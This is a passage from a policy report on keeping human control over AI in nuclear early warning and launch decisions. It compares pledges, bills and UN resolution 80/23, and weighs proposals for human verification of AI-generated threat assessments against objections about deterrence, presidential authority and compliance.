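Negotiators therefore have to agree on a single text, and they could keep the clause, reword it or drop it. In November, Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reported that negotiations were under way. According to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*, they were close to finished by early December, and party leaders were reportedly considering combining the bill with a government funding bill. The bill had not become law by then.

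Bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, including those from Slotkin, Gillibrand and Schiff. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that Democrats won control of both chambers for the next Congress. Most of the senators behind this year's AI proposals are Democrats, so similar bills could return with better prospects in committee, though President Trump could veto them.

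### China, Russia and the United Nations

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was an important statement from China, which had not joined the wider pledge that also covers informing decisions. The statement covers only the launch decision, so an AI system could produce the entire threat assessment without violating it. Neither government agreed to compliance checks.

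The United States and China announced a new dialogue on AI in September 2026, along with a channel for discussing AI incidents. Public descriptions do not include a commitment on nuclear warning. The channel could still help one side ask about an unexplained alarm, if officials could reach each other within minutes.

Russia has not publicly joined either pledge. Its published nuclear policy reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president, which is a kind of launch rule, but it does not mention AI. Its condition of "reliable" data on a missile launch implies that someone must judge the data. The policy does not identify that person or set a standard, so a machine-learning system with an impressive test record might be enough to meet the condition.

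The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, on 1 December 2025, with the United States and Russia among those voting against. The resolution's introductory paragraphs cover assessment in more depth than most national pledges. They list concerns about distorted decision-making, shorter response times, hallucinations and "flawed, inaccurate or misleading outputs" that could lead to accidental nuclear use.

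The introduction also mentions automation bias, but as affecting training data and the design of algorithms. In the experiments with students, pilots and cadets, the bias was in the people who read the machine's advice. The distinction matters for policy because better training data would not by itself make a reviewer look at a second sensor.

The resolution's first operative paragraph demands that "human control and oversight is maintained" over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons. This is broader than the Biden–Xi statement because it covers the whole system. Militaries usually count early warning as part of that system, but the resolution doesn't define the term, so a government could claim that its satellites and intelligence software are separate. Oversight can also mean little more than supervising the system's operators and maintenance, without anyone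 checking a particular warning.

The next paragraph contains a request for nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming that their systems will remain under human control and "will not autonomously initiate decisions" to use nuclear weapons. The request also covers carrying out the policies, and states may voluntarily tell other governments how they have done so. These disclosures could eventually provide useful detail about who reviews a warning and how. But the request allows for national security, which is the reason governments usually give for keeping warning procedures secret. In treaty language, "nuclear-weapon states" means only the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, so India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea could say that the request does not apply to them.

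The resolution "takes note" of the Chinese–American statement on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and of wider wording that also covers the actions that inform such decisions. It attributes the wider wording only to Britain and France, although the United States made the same pledge with them in 2022. Anyone relying on the resolution would think that American policy covered less than it did. The subject is on the agenda again for the Assembly session that opened in September 2026, where the Assembly could use a new resolution to ask all nuclear-armed states to apply the wider wording.

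### The instruments compared

The table lists the main instruments on AI or autonomy. "Assessment" in the third column means that the instrument's wording covers what a leader is told, even if it sets no standard for checking that information.

| Instrument | Operative words | What it binds | Force and status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Human in the loop for actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions | Launch and assessment | Policy; a president can replace it |
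| British, French and American pledge, 2022 | Human control over actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions | Launch and assessment | Political pledge |
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Use of force by weapon systems | Pentagon policy; rewrite ordered in June 2026 |
| Block Nuclear Launch Act, 2023 | Meaningful human control | Launch and targeting | Never enacted; lapsed in January 2025 |
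| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | "Human control over the decision" | Launch | Political pledge |
| Defence act for 2025, section 1638 | "Positive human actions in execution" | Launch | Enacted statement of policy; no penalty |
| Resolution 80/23, 2025 | "Human control and oversight" of the system | Launch; assessment if warning counts as part of the system | Not legally binding |
| Slotkin's bill, S. 4113 | No AI for "execution of launching or detonating" | Launch | Introduced in March 2026; not enacted |
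| Gillibrand's bill, S. 4656 | No AI for "selection of targets" or launch | Launch and targeting; assessment if the secretary designates it | Introduced in June 2026; not enacted |
| Schiff's bill, S. 4697 | No removing a human from "informing and executing" | Launch and assessment, subject to unclear exceptions | Introduced in June 2026; not enacted |
| Senate defence bill for 2027, S. 4784 | No AI for a "decision to initiate" launch | Launch | Approved in committee; still under negotiation in early December 2026 |

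### Older agreements on missile warning

Some binding agreements govern warning, but they predate modern AI. Under a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects, or signs of interference with those systems, that could create a risk of nuclear war. A 1988 agreement requires at least 24 hours' notice before either side launches an ICBM or a submarine-launched ballistic missile. Russia said in 2023 that it would keep giving these notices after suspending New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear forces. India and Pakistan have had a similar agreement on ballistic missile tests since 2005.

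These agreements give a reviewer independent evidence, which the AI pledges do not. A launch notice comes from the other government and does not depend on the satellite or the classifier. However, it must reach the people on duty, and Norway's notice in 1995 did not. It is also limited as evidence because an adversary could announce a test to disguise an attack.

AI could weaken the 1971 agreement without anyone violating it. The duty to call the other side applies when a warning system detects an "unidentified" object. An officer looking at an ambiguous patch of heat would have a clear reason to call. If a classifier had labelled the same patch as a Russian missile with 94% confidence, officials could say they had identified the object and had no duty to ask Moscow.

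## What mandates have been proposed, and what are the objections?

Experts outside government have asked for more than most of these pledges and bills would provide. Some want people to control or check the information behind a nuclear decision. Others want governments to study or test AI systems. Such work could show that a system is unreliable, but it would not stop a particular false warning.

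### Proposals that go beyond the launch

Hamza Chaudhry and Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, made an early proposal in their November 2023 policy brief, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*. They urged the United States to ban or very tightly constrain AI in the highest-risk military decisions, and to require "meaningful human control at each step" of nuclear decision-making, which includes assessing a warning.

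Chaudhry and Klein also doubted that anyone would have time to verify an AI system's conclusions independently while missiles were in flight. If they are right, humans can control each step of tactical warning only if AI is not used in it.

The request closest to human verification comes from Erin Dumbacher, a nuclear security fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations. Dumbacher (2025), in *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday*, an essay that Foreign Affairs published on 29 December, argues that American warning systems are not ready for AI. According to a Bulgarian translation on the news site Dnes.bg, she makes three specific requests:

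- AI tools that combine data should not replace the operators who report incoming ballistic missiles.
- Confirmation of a launch from satellite or radar data should remain only partly automated.
- Participants in critical national security teleconferences should consider only verified and unaltered data.

The third request would apply to the conferences through which a warning reaches the president. It does not specify who would verify the data or how. Dumbacher also wants to keep AI out of nuclear early warning altogether, so the partial automation she accepts is presumably older, rule-based software.

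Dumbacher worries about forgeries as well as sensor errors. A leader who had just watched a convincing deepfake might mistake a Russian missile test for the start of an attack. She notes that President Trump sees deepfakes on his phone and sometimes reposts them. A rule for official conferences would not cover what a president had seen on a phone beforehand, though a reviewer could still warn that a clip was false.

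Shanahan's 2025 article in Arms Control Today called for disclosure of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning. Disclosure would tell leaders that a model had contributed, but not whether it was right. Shanahan also wants senior military and intelligence leaders to begin detailed studies of AI in NC3 and the conventional systems around it, with help from companies and universities. He expects some of these studies may justify outright bans. In a speech on 11 September, *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026), he repeated that the most serious risk may be AI shaping what commanders believe.

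The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, an undated policy memo, proposes assessing AI systems rather than individual warnings. Five bodies, including STRATCOM and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, would write the framework, and STRATCOM and the Pentagon's chief AI office would then apply it. Testers would measure how often a model invents information, attack it as an adversary might, and observe operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure.

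The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, wants every nuclear-armed country to hold "fail-safe reviews", which are independent, periodic examinations of how to prevent accidental, mistaken or unauthorised nuclear use. In the group's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published on 17 September 2026, Isabelle Williams argues that AI undermines assumptions behind earlier reviews, such as the assumption that systems behave largely as designed. She also questions what human control means when leaders rely on AI-generated assessments, but she calls for reviews of the nuclear system, not for a check of each assessment.

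The United States has ordered similar reviews before. In 1990 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney set up an independent fail-safe committee under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations. Congress ordered another independent review in the defence act for fiscal year 2022.

At a meeting of Nobel laureates in Italy on 14 July 2026, Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, called for AI that assists early warning to remain physically disconnected from launch authority (Kimball, 2026, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*). That would prevent a machine from turning its own warning into a launch, but the warning could still mislead a president. Kimball also wants nuclear-armed states to report regularly on the AI in their command systems to an international group of experts.

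Two articles from November 2026 make the case more generally. Agahi, writing for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, argues that AI's effect on nuclear security will depend on its reliability and on safeguards that keep it supporting human judgement. *AI and Nuclear Command*, published by the Arms Control Association in Arms Control Today, calls for security agreements between countries to turn human control into "operational safeguards".

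### What a binding rule would have to define

Experts at a February 2026 roundtable thought that debates about "AI and nuclear" were too vague to be useful. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises their advice, which was to identify the system, its function and the human's role before judging the risk. A binding rule would need at least that much detail.

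A verification mandate would have to specify which systems it covers. A rule limited to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) equipment would miss the ordinary intelligence software that can shape strategic warning, but extending it to every AI tool whose output might reach a nuclear briefing could bring in thousands of tools. Shanahan points out that the Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and that many other systems feed into them. It would be simpler to apply the requirement to each threat assessment. Anyone submitting one to a warning conference would have to state whether machine learning had shaped it and show the result of the human review.

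The rule should also cover tools that are put to new uses. The roundtable report recommends "firebreaks" so that a tool approved for a support task, such as sorting images, cannot gradually come to be used for a more dangerous one without a new review, new tests and fresh authorisation.

**What triggers a review.** The decision to convene a conference on a possible threat would be a better trigger than every potential missile event. About eight such conferences were convened each month in 1979 and early 1980, while the Space Force counts 6,500 events a month. Reviewing all of those events would be impractical, because at five minutes each they would take about 540 hours, or three-quarters of the month for a reviewer's post staffed around the clock. For strategic warning, the trigger could be any assessment that an adversary is preparing to use nuclear weapons.

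Human review triggered by alarms would miss the tracks that the AI had rejected. Spot checks would not help much. If the software discarded about 5,200 tracks a month and one was a real missile, a random sample of 300 would include it only about 6% of the time. Auditors would do better to compare the discarded tracks with launches known from other sources, such as radar records and public announcements.

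The rule should name the post responsible for the review, because "a human" could be anyone at the console. The reviewer should not be the officer who recommends a response, for the reason Hart and Goldwater gave in 1980, and should not work for the office that bought the AI. The military's Personnel Reliability Program already screens people who work with nuclear weapons. In a paper included in the Federation of American Scientists report, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment says he thinks the program will have to expand as AI spreads into nuclear command.

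The review should count as complete only when the reviewer has recorded each important claim as confirmed, rejected or unverified. A claim should count as confirmed only if at least one piece of supporting evidence has not passed through the AI.

Exempting urgent cases from review would exempt every case, because tactical warning is always urgent. If the reviewer's post lost contact, a second post could take over. If sensors had confirmed nuclear explosions on the country's territory, staff could present options without waiting for a review of the earlier warning. Auditors should examine every use of an exception afterwards.

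Congress could put these duties in a public law and leave the time limits, sensors and locations to a classified annex. The public would then know that the duties existed, and an adversary would learn little about how to defeat them.

### Would a check weaken deterrence?

A verification rule could make a first strike look more attractive. If staff could not present nuclear options until radar had confirmed an AI's warning, an adversary might jam or destroy the radars and hope to hit the ICBMs during the delay. The rule could have this effect even if the president would in fact have responded in time.

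The rule might also discourage militaries from using AI that would give leaders more time to decide. The New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* argues that a decision-support tool could help a president compare options more carefully than is now possible in the few minutes available. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) suggests that AI in early warning could greatly reduce the risk of unintended escalation if it gave leaders longer to decide.

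These benefits are compatible with a review, since a check that ends before the briefing causes no delay. The review causes delay only if the result is "unverified" and the staff withhold the options until more evidence arrives. Submarines could still retaliate during that wait, and the sudden loss of several radars would be evidence of an attack. The rule could require reviewers to consider such losses while allowing for the possibility of ordinary faults.

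Delay can also make a crisis safer. A speaker at the roundtable argued that slower human channels, including diplomacy, give countries time to show restraint. This argument will not persuade anyone who considers launch on warning essential, and better wording in a mandate cannot resolve that disagreement.

### What if the machine is right?

A reviewer could reject a correct warning, which may matter more as AI improves. Shanahan expects AI to match or exceed human performance in more national security tasks, while people remain "highly fallible". In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire, two former US officials, discuss what to do when AI outperforms people in areas where governments have insisted on a human in the loop. If software were better than people at recognising an attack, requiring human approval could deprive the country of its chance to respond.

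However, software can be shown to be reliable only at recognising missiles, not nuclear attacks. If it is shown to be reliable at that, reviewers should be reluctant to overrule it on whether an object is a missile, but they need not defer to it on whether the launch is an attack.

A wrong rejection would also do less harm if staff told the president about the disputed warning instead of dropping it. Telling the president gives up some protection against false alarms, because an anxious president might believe the AI, but it is still safer than letting one officer secretly veto a true warning.

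### The president's authority

The US Constitution makes the president commander in chief, so a law letting an officer withhold military options from the president would invite a serious constitutional challenge, and the dispute might arise during an attack. It would also be strange for an unelected reviewer to decide what an elected president may consider.

Congress has constitutional power to make rules for the armed forces. A rule about how staff prepare a briefing is easier to defend than one about what the president may order. The safest version would bind only the staff, so a president who asked for nuclear options would still receive them, along with a clear statement that the warning was unverified.

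This exception leaves a large gap, since a frightened president could invoke it immediately. The rule would still prevent a briefing from moving automatically from a machine's warning to a list of strikes. It would also give the president an honest account of how much anyone knows, which the authority to launch does not provide.

A president could avoid the constitutional question by adopting the rule as policy. The present administration has already accepted the underlying principle. In its report to the 2026 conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to Kimball, it again promised to keep a human in the loop for "informing and executing" the president's nuclear decisions. But another president could cancel such a policy, so Kimball wants legislation.

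### Existing automation

Agahi describes existing American warning systems as semi-automated, with human operators interpreting the results. According to the Federation of American Scientists memo, early-warning sensors already use simpler forms of AI. Critics could therefore ask why a neural network should need a special review when people caught the false alarms that older software caused in 1979 and 1980 without such a review.

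The critics are right that the boundary is awkward. A rule covering only machine learning would not have applied to any known false alarm, and officials could argue for months about whether a particular program counted. A rule covering any software that shapes the assessment would avoid that argument and would probably add little work, since a conference would trigger the check regardless of the software involved.

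The checks used for existing automation may not be good enough for machine learning, whose outputs engineers may be unable to explain. The use of AI may also be growing. Kimball quotes STRATCOM's commander as telling Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to the command's mission of analysing large streams of data. It is unclear from the quote whether that includes missile warnings, which is a good reason to require a list of such systems.

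### Rivals who cannot confirm compliance

One objection to requiring human verification is that countries could not check whether their rivals complied. Inspectors can use satellite images to count missile silos, but not to tell whether a Russian officer examined a second sensor before telephoning Moscow. No country would let a rival's inspectors watch its warning centre during a crisis, and even if inspectors examined the software, operators could change it afterwards. A country that obeyed the rule might therefore accept delays that its rival had secretly avoided.

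Governments have not agreed on what complying with a mandate for human control would require. The Arms Control Association's *Mitigating the Risks of AI in Nuclear Operations* notes that the major nuclear states support keeping a human in the loop but have not agreed how to put the idea into practice or enforce it. In The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University warns that the United States and China could use the same words to justify different amounts of automation. He wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control".

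Compliance by rivals matters less for this safeguard, though, than for limits on weapons. Cutting an arsenal may weaken a country if its rival cheats, but a country that catches its own false alarms becomes safer whatever its rival does, because a mistaken American launch, for example, would bring retaliation against the United States. The main drawback of acting alone is the possible delay in responding to a real attack, which is much the same whether or not Russia has a similar rule.

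The United States would still benefit from other countries' compliance, since a false alarm in Moscow could kill Americans. Governments could exchange definitions, describe their review procedures to an expert group as Kimball suggests, and hold joint exercises with invented data. These steps would not prove what happens in a real warning centre, but they might reveal that two governments had been making the same promise about very different systems.

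### Automation as a threat

The last objection comes from countries that might not want any human check. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (11 August 2026), Schwartz and Horowitz warn that automation could make nuclear threats more believable. In their example, Russia has invaded Estonia and threatens nuclear strikes if NATO intervenes. NATO might doubt that a Russian president would choose a war that could destroy Russia, but the president's reluctance would matter less if a computer would launch the strikes automatically.

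Schwartz and Horowitz tested a scenario like this in a survey experiment with members of the British parliament and the public. They conclude that the risk of countries using automated launch for coercion is "worth taking seriously", and they do not recommend this use. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, however, have proposed automation for defence, arguing in War on the Rocks that the United States needs its own "dead hand" to deter an attack on Washington.

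Human verification would weaken the threat of an automated launch. An automated launch system must also determine automatically whether its trigger has occurred, for example whether NATO forces have entered Estonia. If a person had to confirm that first, NATO could again hope that the person would refuse.

An automated nuclear threat also endangers the country that makes it, because a false reading could start a war that nobody had chosen. A country whose submarines can survive a first strike has less need to accept that risk. Countries attracted to automated threats are unlikely to adopt human verification, which is one reason to expect it to spread slowly. Their rivals, however, have more reason to adopt it, because an automated system might interpret their reaction to a false alarm as preparation for an attack. In June 1980, for example, a false alarm led American bomber crews to start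 their engines.

### How auditors could check a secret system

An audit can be kept secret. Congress's auditors at the GAO examined NORAD's warning computers after the false alarms, and they could also examine the review of AI-generated assessments. The Pentagon's inspector general or an independent fail-safe panel with security clearances could do the same.

The Federation of American Scientists memo is weak on independence. It would put STRATCOM and the chief AI office in charge of applying the risk framework, although STRATCOM would use the resulting systems and the AI office promotes AI across the department. Both have knowledge that testers need, but neither should have the final word on whether the tests were adequate. The memo would also add DARPA and the AI office to the Nuclear Weapons Council, a group of senior officials that approves military requirements. This would give the council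 more technical expertise but would not make it an outside auditor.

The auditors would first need a list of every AI tool that can contribute to a threat assessment. If they traced a claim in a finished briefing to an unlisted tool, they would know the list was incomplete.

They could then pick past warnings at random and use the computer logs to see how reviewers had reached their conclusions. Someone might alter the logs after a mistake, so to make changes detectable, a warning centre could compute a cryptographic hash of each day's log and send it to the auditors immediately. The hash is a short code that changes if anyone edits the log, and it reveals nothing useful about the contents. Years later, the auditors could recompute the hash from the stored log and check whether the two matched. This would expose later changes but not events that the system had failed to record, so the recording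 would have to be automatic.

The team would need an unusual mix of skills. Williams observes that the people who build advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations, while many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI. The roundtable participants added that AI models can be very good at one task and unexpectedly poor at a similar one, so auditors would learn little from a certificate for general use. They favoured testing the people and the AI together.

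The detailed results would have to stay secret, because an adversary could exploit a published weakness. The auditors could still tell the public how many reviews they examined, whether reviewers met the required standard, and whether the military fixed earlier faults. The full report would go to the congressional committees, whose members could withhold money from a system that kept failing.

### Alternatives to human review

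Governments could instead keep AI out of nuclear warning. Dumbacher favours this for now, though she would allow AI in nuclear command for cybersecurity, office work and simple jobs such as making sure backup power works. Shanahan, while director of the Pentagon's AI centre, called himself a strong supporter of military AI but said nuclear command and control was the "one area where I pause", according to Breaking Defense's *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control* (2019).

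A ban on AI in early-warning equipment would be easier to audit than a human review, because inspectors would only have to look for machine learning, not judge how carefully someone had checked its output. But a ban would give up any reduction in false tracks that AI might bring. Shaw and colleagues, who also describe the dangers, list "improved warning confidence" as an opportunity of commercial technology. A ban would also miss AI-written text that entered through ordinary intelligence reports.

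Abandoning launch on warning would do more to relieve the time pressure. Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to move away from postures that call for prompt retaliation. That change would help whether a false warning came from AI or from a faulty chip, but it would mean relying more on submarines and bombers. It would not protect against a president who struck first because an AI had predicted an attack. Chaudhry and Klein's proposal that the United States formally renounce first strikes addresses that danger, as long as a president keeps the promise in a crisis.

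A third approach would require confirmation from a channel without AI before anyone presents nuclear options. A radar with older software could provide this automatically, without depending on an officer's alertness. The military would have to keep that channel separate even as it merges its other data. Radar confirmation would still come late, and radar would confirm a harmless rocket as readily as a hostile one.

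Better hotlines would help most with that last problem, since the other government knows what it has launched. Jiang proposes a US-China military hotline for AI incidents. The two governments agreed on an incident channel in September 2026, but War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that the agreement includes no way to enforce or check compliance. The article treats the channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step to reduce secrecy and misunderstanding.

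Shared data could be more useful than a telephone call. In December 1999, Russian and American officers began monitoring missile-warning data together in Colorado, in case the date change to 2000 caused false alarms. The two countries agreed in 2000 to open a permanent centre in Moscow, but it never opened.

The table applies each safeguard to four kinds of error.

| Safeguard | AI classifier mistakes sunlight for missiles | Language model wrongly predicts an attack | Older software displays a false raid | Harmless rocket looks like an attack |
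|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | Helps if other evidence arrives in time | Can catch invented facts but may not settle intent | Helps only if the rule covers all software | Helps if the reviewer knows about the launch |
| No AI in warning | Prevents it, but older software can make the same mistake | Helps only if the ban covers ordinary intelligence work | No help | No help |
| No launch on warning | Gives leaders time to discover the error | Little help against a decision to strike first | Gives leaders time to discover the error | Gives leaders time to discover the error |
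| Confirmation without AI | Catches it once radar can check | Cannot settle intent | Helps only if the rule covers all warnings | Confirms that the rocket is real |
| Hotline | Helps if leaders believe the denial | Helps if leaders believe the denial | Helps if leaders believe the denial | Helps most if notice arrives before launch |

None of these safeguards deals well with a wrong prediction by a language model. Sensors cannot detect what an adversary intends, and a government planning an attack would deny it on a hotline. A narrower rule could cover this case by letting staff cite an AI's prediction as grounds for collecting more intelligence, contacting the other government or protecting the country's leaders, but not for presenting nuclear options. To present those options, staff would need evidence that the adversary had acted.
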